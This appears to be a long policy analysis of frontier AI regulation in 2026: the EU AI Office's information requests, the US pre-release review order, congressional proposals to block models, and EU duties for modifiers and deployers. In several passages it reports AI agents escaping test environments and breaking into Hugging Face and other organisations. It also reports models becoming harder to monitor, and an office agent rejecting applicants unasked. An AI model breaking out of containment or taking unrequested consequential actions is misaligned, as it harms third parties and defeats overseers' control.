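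The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information", but that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the office wanted to know how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders and how they monitor a model's use after release.

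Separately, the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Henning's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that these companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. A company that doesn't answer the first request gets a second, and can be fined if it ignores that too. Publishing the summary is one of the Act's easiest duties, yet a year after it took effect, many developers had provided only a sketchy summary or none.

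Two incidents in the summer were a harder test. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the office's security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

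In November, the Commission questioned both companies again. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked for information on reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If they are, the monitoring that companies described in August may already be less effective.

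Neither company has been fined or had a model restricted. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January, but the Commission said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026)).

Four months is not slow for the Commission. The Digital Services Act's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X that December. It fined X €120 million two years later. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would release about 13 new models in two years, so a fine could concern a model that customers no longer use. An order to restrict a model would have to come much sooner to be useful.

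### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The break-ins happened before the companies had placed the models on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also doubts that an escape from a test counts as putting a product into service.

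According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), an anonymous European Commission official said that the EU AI Office would not police the testing itself, but that the AI Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Hugging Face break-in affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

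The Act's wording partly supports both sides. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which supports Scannell. However, developers of models with systemic risk must assess dangers that stem from a model's development as well as its use, and that duty would make little sense if everything before release were irrelevant. The Commission's case therefore looks stronger for a model that the company later sold in Europe, whose risk assessment should have covered the tests, than for an experimental model that never left the company except by accident. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

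New York's law might not have covered the break-ins either. It treats a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident when it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported injuries from the break-ins. Other parts of the definition might apply, but a law written for catastrophes is poorly suited to smaller incidents, even ones that could have warned of a catastrophe.

### Relying on companies' own statements

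Developers make most of the measurements these laws depend on. They calculate their own compute, run their own evaluations and decide which events are serious enough to report. In November, the Future Society and two other campaign groups objected in an open letter that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on self-declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about compute and test results itself. Members of the Scientific Panel had already warned Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported.

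The AI Office doesn't have to rely on what companies tell it. It can evaluate models itself, and it has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on a model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules. But it may not have enough staff to use these powers. In July, it had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. If more than 60 models are above the threshold, the office has little more than half a safety specialist per model, though some of those models are no longer in use and many share a developer. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. The campaign group Pour Demain, which also signed the letter, thinks the office needs at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

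Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI suggests concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models. This is sensible for a small office and fits the argument for regulating developers. But it leaves the rest of the market to self-reporting, and Kimi K3 showed how quickly a company outside the leading group can catch up.

Outside evaluators could do some of the checking, but a company that chooses and pays its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. The AI Office has held a workshop on what qualifications and independence to require of evaluators. Few people have the skills to test the most advanced models, and many of these people work for the companies that make the models.

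### Foreign developers and small firms

The AI Act formally applies to Moonshot in Beijing as it does to Mistral in Paris. EU tech chief Virkkunen confirmed that Chinese start-ups had also received requests for information, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). A Chinese company that wants European customers has a reason to answer, but one that publishes weights for anyone to download and has no staff or assets in Europe has much less reason. The Commission could fine such a company but might struggle to collect the fine.

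If a regulator ordered the withdrawal of an open-weight model, cloud hosts in Europe would probably stop offering it, and hospitals and banks would be reluctant to use it. The order would not affect criminals who already had the weights. For open-weight models, the useful duties are the ones a developer performs before publication, such as testing for dangerous abilities and removing them where it can.

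Small developers have the opposite concern, that the rules are too strict for them. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and evaluators over billions in revenue, while a start-up has to pay for them out of its research budget. The EU's maximum fine is also larger relative to turnover for small firms, because the €15 million figure applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. A firm with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30 per cent of that, although fines have to be proportionate.

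Supporters of the Act answer that few small firms are affected, because most of them adapt other companies' models and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't make them providers. That argument will weaken when the cost of training above 10^25 FLOP, once $25 million, falls to $6 million and a start-up can afford it. The Commission could exempt small companies by revenue, as California and New York largely do, but a model that can break into a bank is just as dangerous when its developer has little revenue. The Commission would do better to lift the extra duties from harmless models quickly, which the Act already allows, and keep them for dangerous models, regardless of who makes them.

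## Government review before release and powers to block a model

The AI Act and the laws of California and New York require developers to test and report on their own models, but each developer still decides when to release one. Under a release gate, a developer can't release a model until somebody else has checked it.

Suppose a government wants to stop the release of models that can break into well-defended networks. It first needs a threshold, such as an amount of training compute or a score on a hacking test, so that developers know whether their models need review. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold gives testers access to it, ideally including a version without safeguards, since attackers may get around those. The testers, who may be officials or an approved outside organisation, try the model on simulated networks and have to finish by a deadline. If it does too well, the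 government can refuse the release or attach conditions, such as stronger filters or an early release to defenders only. A developer that disagrees needs a court or tribunal that can decide within weeks, because the model would be obsolete after a year.

The effect of government review depends heavily on what happens if the authority does nothing. An approval system makes the developer wait for permission, so an overworked authority holds up the release. With a power to block, the developer can release the model unless the authority objects, which means a model gets through if the authority is overworked. Drug regulators use approval, while the American bills that would let the government stop a model rely on a power to block. The existing US review includes neither an approval requirement nor a power to block.

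### The American review

The Trump administration took a hands-off approach to AI until the spring of 2026. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) links the change partly to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had called too dangerous for public release.

On 5 May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI can evaluate their models before and after release, and the companies may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so all five major American laboratories now give CAISI early access, according to *Google,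 Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in Tom's Hardware.

An executive order then added a review led by the security agencies. President Donald Trump cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May, telling reporters the order might get in the way of America's lead over China (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The version he signed on 2 June cut the proposed review from 90 days to 30 (Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

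Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. This early release is meant to help organisations such as power companies and hospitals strengthen their defences. The 30 days end with the release to these partners, not with the public release as news reports often suggest, so the public may wait longer.

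The order attaches no consequence to a bad result. It rules out any mandatory licence or permission for new models, so a developer can skip the review or ignore the testers' findings, and has no decision to appeal. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, which approves American medicines, but the May draft and the final order both ruled it out, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. TechTarget (2026) suggests that companies with government contracts might have to take part anyway.

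The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework for these reviews. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026)). Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) describes it as a test of advanced American models. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026)). It had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

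Little is publicly known about how developers have used the framework since. Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the tasks could train a model for them. That reason doesn't apply to the deadlines, the list of what developers hand over or the number of models reviewed. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether a review has ever changed or delayed a release.

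Thirty days is probably enough to run existing tests, which take METR and the AI Security Institute days or weeks. It is too short to build a test for a new danger, as the institute's months of work on Zero Energy showed.

### What Congress has proposed

Four proposals go further than the order. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill on the most advanced models (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September, the terms of a Senate draft became public (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October, Politico published a bill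 that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) gives the bill's main terms.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who tests | Power to block | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers, with a role for independent verifiers | None reported | Bars laws on developing models for three years |
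| FRONTIER Act | Training above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for bigger developers | Licensed independent verifiers, for the biggest developers | Commerce secretary, for 45 or 90 days at a time | Bars state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft | The most advanced models | Not agreed | The government, subject to challenge in federal court | Overrides state AI laws |
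| Anthropic's bill | Not reported | Evaluators without a licence | Only if the government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some state laws |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed blocking power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, a developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could request a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington.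 Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

This bill would not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. The secretary could intervene only if the model posed a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's bill would require the case to go to court before an order was issued, so a model could stay in use while the judge decided. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model could be offline while the case was argued. Safety advocates called Anthropic's version weaker than the main bill before Congress.

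The Senate draft combines a power to block models with a duty of care, which would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that companies had taken reasonable steps. Senators had not agreed who would run the tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts.

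The most contentious part of the Great American AI Act is its effect on state law. States could still regulate how people use AI but not how companies develop it. A document from Trahan's office says the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Brad Carson, head of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that this turns a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but thinks its sweeping override makes it harmful overall. There is also opposition from the right, where the Texas Republican Chip Roy called an override a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

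The FRONTIER Act addresses some of this criticism, because it overrides state law only on the subjects it regulates and preserves laws on deployers, users and minors. A single federal authority also makes sense for blocking powers, since states could otherwise reach different decisions on the same model. Anthropic has said that the wording on state law in its own bill was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

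Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. The Obernolte–Trahan draft is still a draft, and the FRONTIER Act has been pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

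Bills that don't pass by 3 January lapse with the old Congress, and Democrats are set to control both chambers of the new one (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). The Commerce Committee's top Democrat, who would normally become its chair, has published a separate framework on catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*), so the new Senate may not start from the Cruz–Klobuchar draft. Any bill would still need a two-thirds vote in both chambers or the signature of the president, whose own order rules out licensing.

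### What carries over from drug approval

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) makes the most developed case for a true approval system. The British research institute interviewed 20 experts and reviewed the literature on how the FDA regulates its riskiest medical devices. It recommends that regulators approve foundation models before they reach the market, and that critical or high-risk uses require a separate approval. The paper argues from analogy, so it can't show that approval would work for AI, but it identifies which parts of the FDA's system reduce risk.

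Of the FDA's powers, access to information is the one that applies best to foundation models. The FDA can inspect a company's data, processes and systems at will, and model testers need similar access to training records, internal test results and versions of the model without safeguards. A review that relied on a developer's own summary would have the same weakness as the EU's self-declarations.

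The burden of proof used in drug approval is harder to apply to models. A drug company has to show in trials that a particular dose works and is acceptably safe for patients with a particular disease. A model has no fixed set of uses when its developer releases it. The developer can show that the model failed to break into a test network, but no trial could show that it is safe for everything people might try. Regulators would therefore have to name the dangers in advance, such as help with biological weapons. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that FDA-style review may miss unexpected capabilities, and suggests compensating with more monitoring after release.

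Approving one fixed product is the part of pre-release review that suits foundation models least. A pill keeps the same ingredients for years, while OpenAI released a new model about every eight weeks in 2026, and vendors also change models already in service. Reviewing every change would overwhelm the regulator, but reviewing only the first version would soon leave most of the market unchecked. The institute recommends that developers describe planned and foreseeable changes in the first assessment. The regulator could then approve a range of changes in advance, such as any update that doesn't raise the model's score on hacking tests by more than a set amount, and ask for a new review of changes outside that range.

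The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses a similar idea, which it calls "substantial modification". Releasing a model's weights, letting customers fine-tune it or adding a feature can count as one if the change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to publish a new report on the model, but still wouldn't need approval.

An approval system also needs a large regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute points to Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which had more than 1,000 staff, and argues that an EU agency for AI should have far more money than its British equivalents. The EU's AI Office is still much smaller than the Civil Aviation Authority was.

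### Four models at the gate

Government review before release works best for a hosted model such as GPT-6.2 Astra. The developer can give testers the same version that customers will use, postpone the launch if the testers find a problem, and later correct a danger they missed. Updates are the weak point, because the developer could replace a version approved in November with an unreviewed one in January unless the rules required another check.

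Government review before release matters more for open-weight models because nobody can reverse the publication of weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights within days of the worrying British and American test results. A binding 30-day review, starting when K3 first became available to users in mid-July, would have kept the weights private until mid-August and given the authority about three weeks to act on those results.

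The FRONTIER Act counts such a model's help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk only if that help is "not publicly available", so a developer could argue that an older open-weight model already has the same ability. Another clause weakens this defence, because it excuses a model for repeating public information only if people can find that information outside any foundation model. If courts accepted the defence, each open-weight release could make the next one harder to block.

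K3 is also a foreign model, and the American framework apparently covers only American ones. The FRONTIER Act would apply to any developer operating in American interstate or foreign commerce, which could include a Chinese company that sells access to Americans. But as in the EU, a fine would be hard to collect from a developer without local staff or assets. CAISI could still test the model once it was public, which could help warn defenders but couldn't delay the release. The Great American AI Act would give the centre's evaluations a firmer legal basis, including those of competitors' systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

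Foreign models could also escape the FRONTIER Act by falling below its compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, for example, used only about a thirtieth of that amount. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so they could exempt harmless models as computing gets cheaper but could not cover a dangerous model trained with less compute.

A model used only inside its developer's company never goes through a review before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and other organisations in the summer of 2026 were still in testing. The executive order lets developers consult the government during development, but it ties early access to a planned release. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model. It would also treat any loss of control as a reportable incident, without New York's requirement that somebody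 be hurt. But the secretary can't act on an escape that nobody reports. Only the biggest developers would have a verifier with access to their records at any time, so oversight of a smaller laboratory's internal models would depend on the laboratory's honesty.

### Withdrawal after release

Withdrawal works for models that a developer or cloud company hosts, because closing a few services cuts off nearly all users. It can also be partial. The FRONTIER Act's power to "restrict" would let the secretary order a filter on hacking requests and leave the rest of the model running. A filter would usually be better than a shutdown for customers such as the London hospital, whose discharge tool uses models that people elsewhere might misuse.

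An order would also have to cover closely related models. A provisional order followed by a final one would last up to 135 days. OpenAI would release about two more models in that time at its 2026 pace, and an order that named only one version could leave the same flaw unaddressed in the next.

Withdrawing an open-weight model still has some effect. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants cloud companies and model-sharing sites to restrict or remove harmful models, and to report those they can't take down. That would mainly affect people who lack the hardware to run a large model themselves. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are narrower, since they apply to the frontier developer's own activities. An order would stop the developer from distributing more copies, but would not by itself require a separate hosting company to delete its copy.

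The EU's AI Office has not yet used its power to order a withdrawal, so there is no evidence of how quickly customers would adapt.

### Whether a gate is worth its costs

Trump objected in May that review would delay releases. If there are enough testers, a 30-day review doesn't necessarily reduce the number of models a company releases in a year, because it moves every launch back by the same amount. It does reduce the company's lead over competitors. In early December, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the leading proprietary models, so 30 days is about a third of that lead. American developers could use the time to fix problems, and trusted partners could use it to repair their systems, so a month's delay is easier to defend for a model with new hacking abilities than for a slightly better chatbot.

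Political misuse is a more serious problem. A government that can block a model can threaten a company whose chatbot criticises it, or favour a company that supports it. The White House itself said that overseeing models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to the law firm King & Spalding. The FRONTIER Act limits this danger by requiring written findings, expiry dates, court review and reports to Congress. It also bars federal officials from using any other means to restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk. These safeguards would be less useful if the main evidence were a classified test, because judges tend to defer to the government on national security. Anthropic's requirement that the government go to court first offers more protection against abuse, but slows the response in an emergency.

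The tests are also immature. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones only once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 per cent, all ten attempts would fail about 35 per cent of the time, and a gate that blocks a model only after a success would let it through. Thirty attempts would reduce that chance to about 4 per cent but cost three times as much. More attempts don't help with a danger that nobody has thought to test. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this, as a verifier would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

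Review before release can benefit large companies, since they can bear the cost more easily than small ones and may help write the rules. Stan (2026), *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out when the White House previewed its framework, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. The FRONTIER Act reserves its most expensive requirements for companies that spend at least $10 billion on AI. This protects small firms but means that a smaller laboratory could release a dangerous model without an independent assessment. A government could avoid choosing between cost and safety by paying for the tests itself, which would cost $60 million for 60 models at $1 million each.

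The main argument for requiring government approval before release is that a single decision then covers everyone. After release, an authority may have to deal with thousands of companies and an unknown number of private copies. But a mistaken refusal denies the model to everyone, including security teams that would have used it to find flaws. Requiring approval is therefore easiest to justify when the possible harm is very large, a test can detect it and nobody can undo the release. Open-weight models with strong hacking abilities meet all three conditions. For most hosted models, early testing and the power to restrict them quickly would give much of the same protection with less delay.

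## Legal duties on those who modify and deploy models

A government that reviews a model before release tests the version its developer submits. Afterwards, a software company may fine-tune it, a recruitment agency may use it to rank applicants, and an employer may reject people because of the ranking. Lawmakers have to decide what legal duties each party owes to the people affected.

### Three ways to deal with modified models

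Williams and colleagues compare three approaches. A government can regulate downstream developers directly, make upstream developers limit the risks of modification, or pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and liability law.

Direct regulation could require downstream developers to register, test their modified models and report incidents. A regulator could then act against a company that had removed a model's safeguards, even if the upstream developer did nothing. The main difficulty is the number of parties to supervise. In early 2025, the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them modified versions of others. Spending one hour on each would occupy about 560 full-time staff for a year. Compliance is also harder for small firms, so some might leave the market and others might ignore the rules. A firm that wants to comply may still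 be unable to find or fix a problem if it can access the model only through an API.

Regulating only upstream developers keeps the number of regulated parties small. These developers could vet customers before allowing fine-tuning, block training on data about biological weapons, or leave a safety margin for likely modifications. But most of these controls don't work on downloaded weights, and the regulator would have no direct power over a downstream developer that got round them. An upstream developer could also set up a subsidiary to do training that it is forbidden to do itself. Cautious developers might ban useful modifications or store customers' chats for longer.

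Guidance and liability law cost the least, and courts can deal with harms legislators did not foresee. However, firms with little money may ignore guidance, and injured people may struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and requiring upstream developers, once they are regulated, to take likely modifications into account. They would add duties for downstream developers only if harm continued. The rule they sketch would cover anyone who modifies an already regulated model and either knowingly weakens its safeguards significantly or has other reasons to expect an unacceptable risk. These developers would have to register and show that they had the risk under control.

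This rule suits deliberate misuse better than accidents. The developers of the clinical assistant in the *SafeTune* experiment could have argued that they did not know fine-tuning had weakened its refusals. Aviation law is a better model for such cases. A company that wants to fit new winglets to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, and to get one it must show how the winglets affect the whole aircraft. A similar rule would have required the assistant's developers to test its refusals as well as its medical knowledge. Aviation authorities also exempt minor changes from the full procedure, and an AI regulator would have to do the same to cope with the number of modified models.

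### The one-third rule

The AI Act accepts that fine-tuning can produce a new model but doesn't specify when. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) takes the view that a downstream developer becomes the provider of a modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, it uses the compute spent on the modification:

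*C_mod* > *C_orig* / 3

Here *C_orig* is the training compute of the original model and *C_mod* is that of the modification. If the modifier can neither know nor estimate *C_orig*, the guidelines instead use a third of either the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP or the Commission's indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP.

| Original model | What the modifier knows | Line for becoming a provider |
|---|---|---|
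| Trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP | The original compute | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Has systemic risk | Cannot know or estimate the compute | One third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Other general-purpose model | Cannot know or estimate the compute | One third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The substitute threshold can be much lower. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model in the top row. If it knows the model's original training compute, it is well below the threshold. Otherwise the substitute applies, and the company exceeds it and becomes a provider. An upstream developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore leave its customers with more duties.

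A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and take on the other duties for models with systemic risk.

Very few companies that modify a model will use enough compute to meet the Commission's criterion. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so they would need to train on about a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as "primarily forward-looking".

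### Cheap changes with large effects

*SafeTune* trained its assistant on 8,000 conversations, which was enough to weaken the model's refusals. At 500 tokens each, those conversations total four million tokens. If the original model had been trained on one trillion tokens, a modest number today, one pass through the conversations would take four millionths of the original compute, less than 1/80,000 of the threshold.

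Changes that make a model more capable fall outside the one-third rule just as easily. Toolformer's large compute-equivalent gain came from fine-tuning that used about 0.1 per cent of the original compute, and scaffolding needs no training at all. The rule therefore misses the low-compute modifications that research has shown to be risky.

The European Commission could in theory still treat a modification that uses little compute as significant, because compute is only an indicator and the legal test concerns the model's capabilities and risks. But companies will probably rely on the Commission's question-and-answer page, which says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Neither that page nor the Commission's guidelines are binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice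 can settle what the AI Act means.

According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the original provider appears to remain responsible for a model that someone else modifies below the threshold. The law firm notes a likely exception for a customer that markets the modified model under its own name. The Commission considers control over the weights an important factor in deciding who modified a model, so a customer that fine-tunes through an API, with the model staying on the developer's servers, may not count as the modifier.

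Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose keeping a compute threshold but adding a check for new or increased risks. They borrow an engineering method in which a company lists the ways a product could fail and rates each one by its severity, how often it is likely to happen and how hard it is to detect. The clinical assistant would rate poorly on severity and detection, since a dangerous answer could hurt a patient and a test of medical knowledge wouldn't reveal the problem. The check would catch risky changes that use little compute, but it depends on the modifier's honesty and skill, while anyone with the right records can verify a compute figure.

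The Commission has said it may change its approach as the technology develops, but its question-and-answer page still gave the figure as one third in April 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* covers a separate set of answers from the AI Office on how duties can shift when another party modifies a model.

### Duties that follow the use

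The AI Act has a second set of rules that depend on a system's purpose. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of, or is itself, one of certain regulated products that need an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, education and credit scoring.

The provider of a high-risk system has the heaviest duties, and Article 25 lists three ways another company can take them on.

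| Trigger in Article 25 | Example in recruitment |
|---|---|
| Putting its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market | An agency resells a vendor's CV screener under its own brand |
| Substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk | A retailer makes a screener for shop-floor applicants assess staff for promotion and analyse videos |
| Changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | A firm turns a general chatbot into a CV screener |

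*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chatbot and connects to it through an API. The company's software sends a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, and receives a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company has not trained anything, so it is far below the one-third compute threshold. But it has given the system a high-risk purpose, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

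As a provider, the company has to manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of any data it uses for training or testing, write technical documentation, and build in logs and human oversight. Before launch, it has to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and register it in an EU database. For recruitment systems, the company can do this assessment itself. If it offers the screener to other employers, it must also give them instructions. The chatbot's original provider has to help the company with information and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that others must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

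An employer that uses the screener is a deployer. Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them, and tell staff and their representatives before using such a system on employees. It must also assign oversight to people with the training and authority to overrule the system. If the company that built the screener uses it for its own hiring, it has both the provider's and the deployer's duties.

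Oversight can easily fail even when the employer appoints a competent person. If a screening system picks 50 people from 2,000 applicants, a recruiter who reads only the shortlist will never see a good candidate it rejected. Reading a random 100 of the 1,950 rejected applications would help. If the system had wrongly rejected 3 per cent of the 1,950, the sample would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those applications.

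These high-risk duties have been postponed until December 2027. By October 2026, only one of the official standards meant to explain them had come out, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. Some separate transparency duties have applied since August 2026. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and deployers must disclose deepfakes, certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest and the use of emotion recognition, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* explains. Piñeiro's (2026) *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* reports that the Commission published its guidelines on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the transparency duties took effect.

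### When the purpose is unclear

A dedicated CV screener has an obvious purpose, but many employers give all their staff a general assistant. Schnurr describes a human resources department that still ranks candidates by hand but uses the assistant to summarise CVs and compare applicants' skills. It is unclear whether this use changes the assistant's purpose enough to make the employer a provider. If it does, many ordinary employers could face duties designed for software makers. Otherwise, an employer could get much of the benefit of a screener without those duties, especially if recruiters rely on the comparisons. Some employers won't know the question arises, because their staff may be doing this in personal chatbot accounts.

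The chatbot's vendor might be responsible instead. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that the user of a general-purpose system decides its purpose and may therefore take on the provider's duties. But under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk from the start if its vendor presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the vendor's advertising promotes them.

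This matters for the company with the screener because the rule on changes of purpose covers only systems that were not already high-risk. If the vendor's chatbot was high-risk from the start, the company would take on a provider's duties only if it substantially modified the chatbot or sold it under its own name. The draft usefully pushes vendors to describe their products more carefully, but it could also lead them to forbid high-risk uses throughout their materials while customers continue those uses.

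Updates cause similar uncertainty. Schnurr considers a vendor that replaces the model inside a screener with a newer one, significantly changing the screener's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the provider planned for such changes in its original assessment. At OpenAI's 2026 release pace, a provider that adopted every new model would face this question six or seven times a year, so it has a strong reason to describe planned changes broadly. But if the description is too broad, the original assessment won't reveal much about the version that applicants face.

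### Agents that choose their own tasks

Suppose a manager asks an office agent to fill a warehouse vacancy by Friday. The agent finds the applications in a shared mailbox, ranks them, rejects most and invites four people to interview. The manager never asked for a ranking, and the vendor sold the agent as a general office assistant. Schnurr concludes that Article 25 is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, because the rule depends on a person or company having decided to change the purpose.

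The Commission's draft guidelines settle only part of this. If the vendor marketed the agent for any office task without excluding hiring, the agent would be high-risk from the start and the vendor would be its provider. A manager's approval of the shortlist wouldn't change that, because human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes. If the vendor had clearly excluded hiring, it would be harder to say whether the vendor or the employer is the provider. The vendor could have foreseen that customers would use an office agent for hiring, but the employer gave it access to the mailbox and benefits from the result.

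The rules on suppliers are also hard to apply to agents. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its tools and components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. But while working, an agent may choose a tool from a supplier its provider has never heard of. The provider could limit the agent to approved suppliers, but that would remove some of the flexibility customers pay for.

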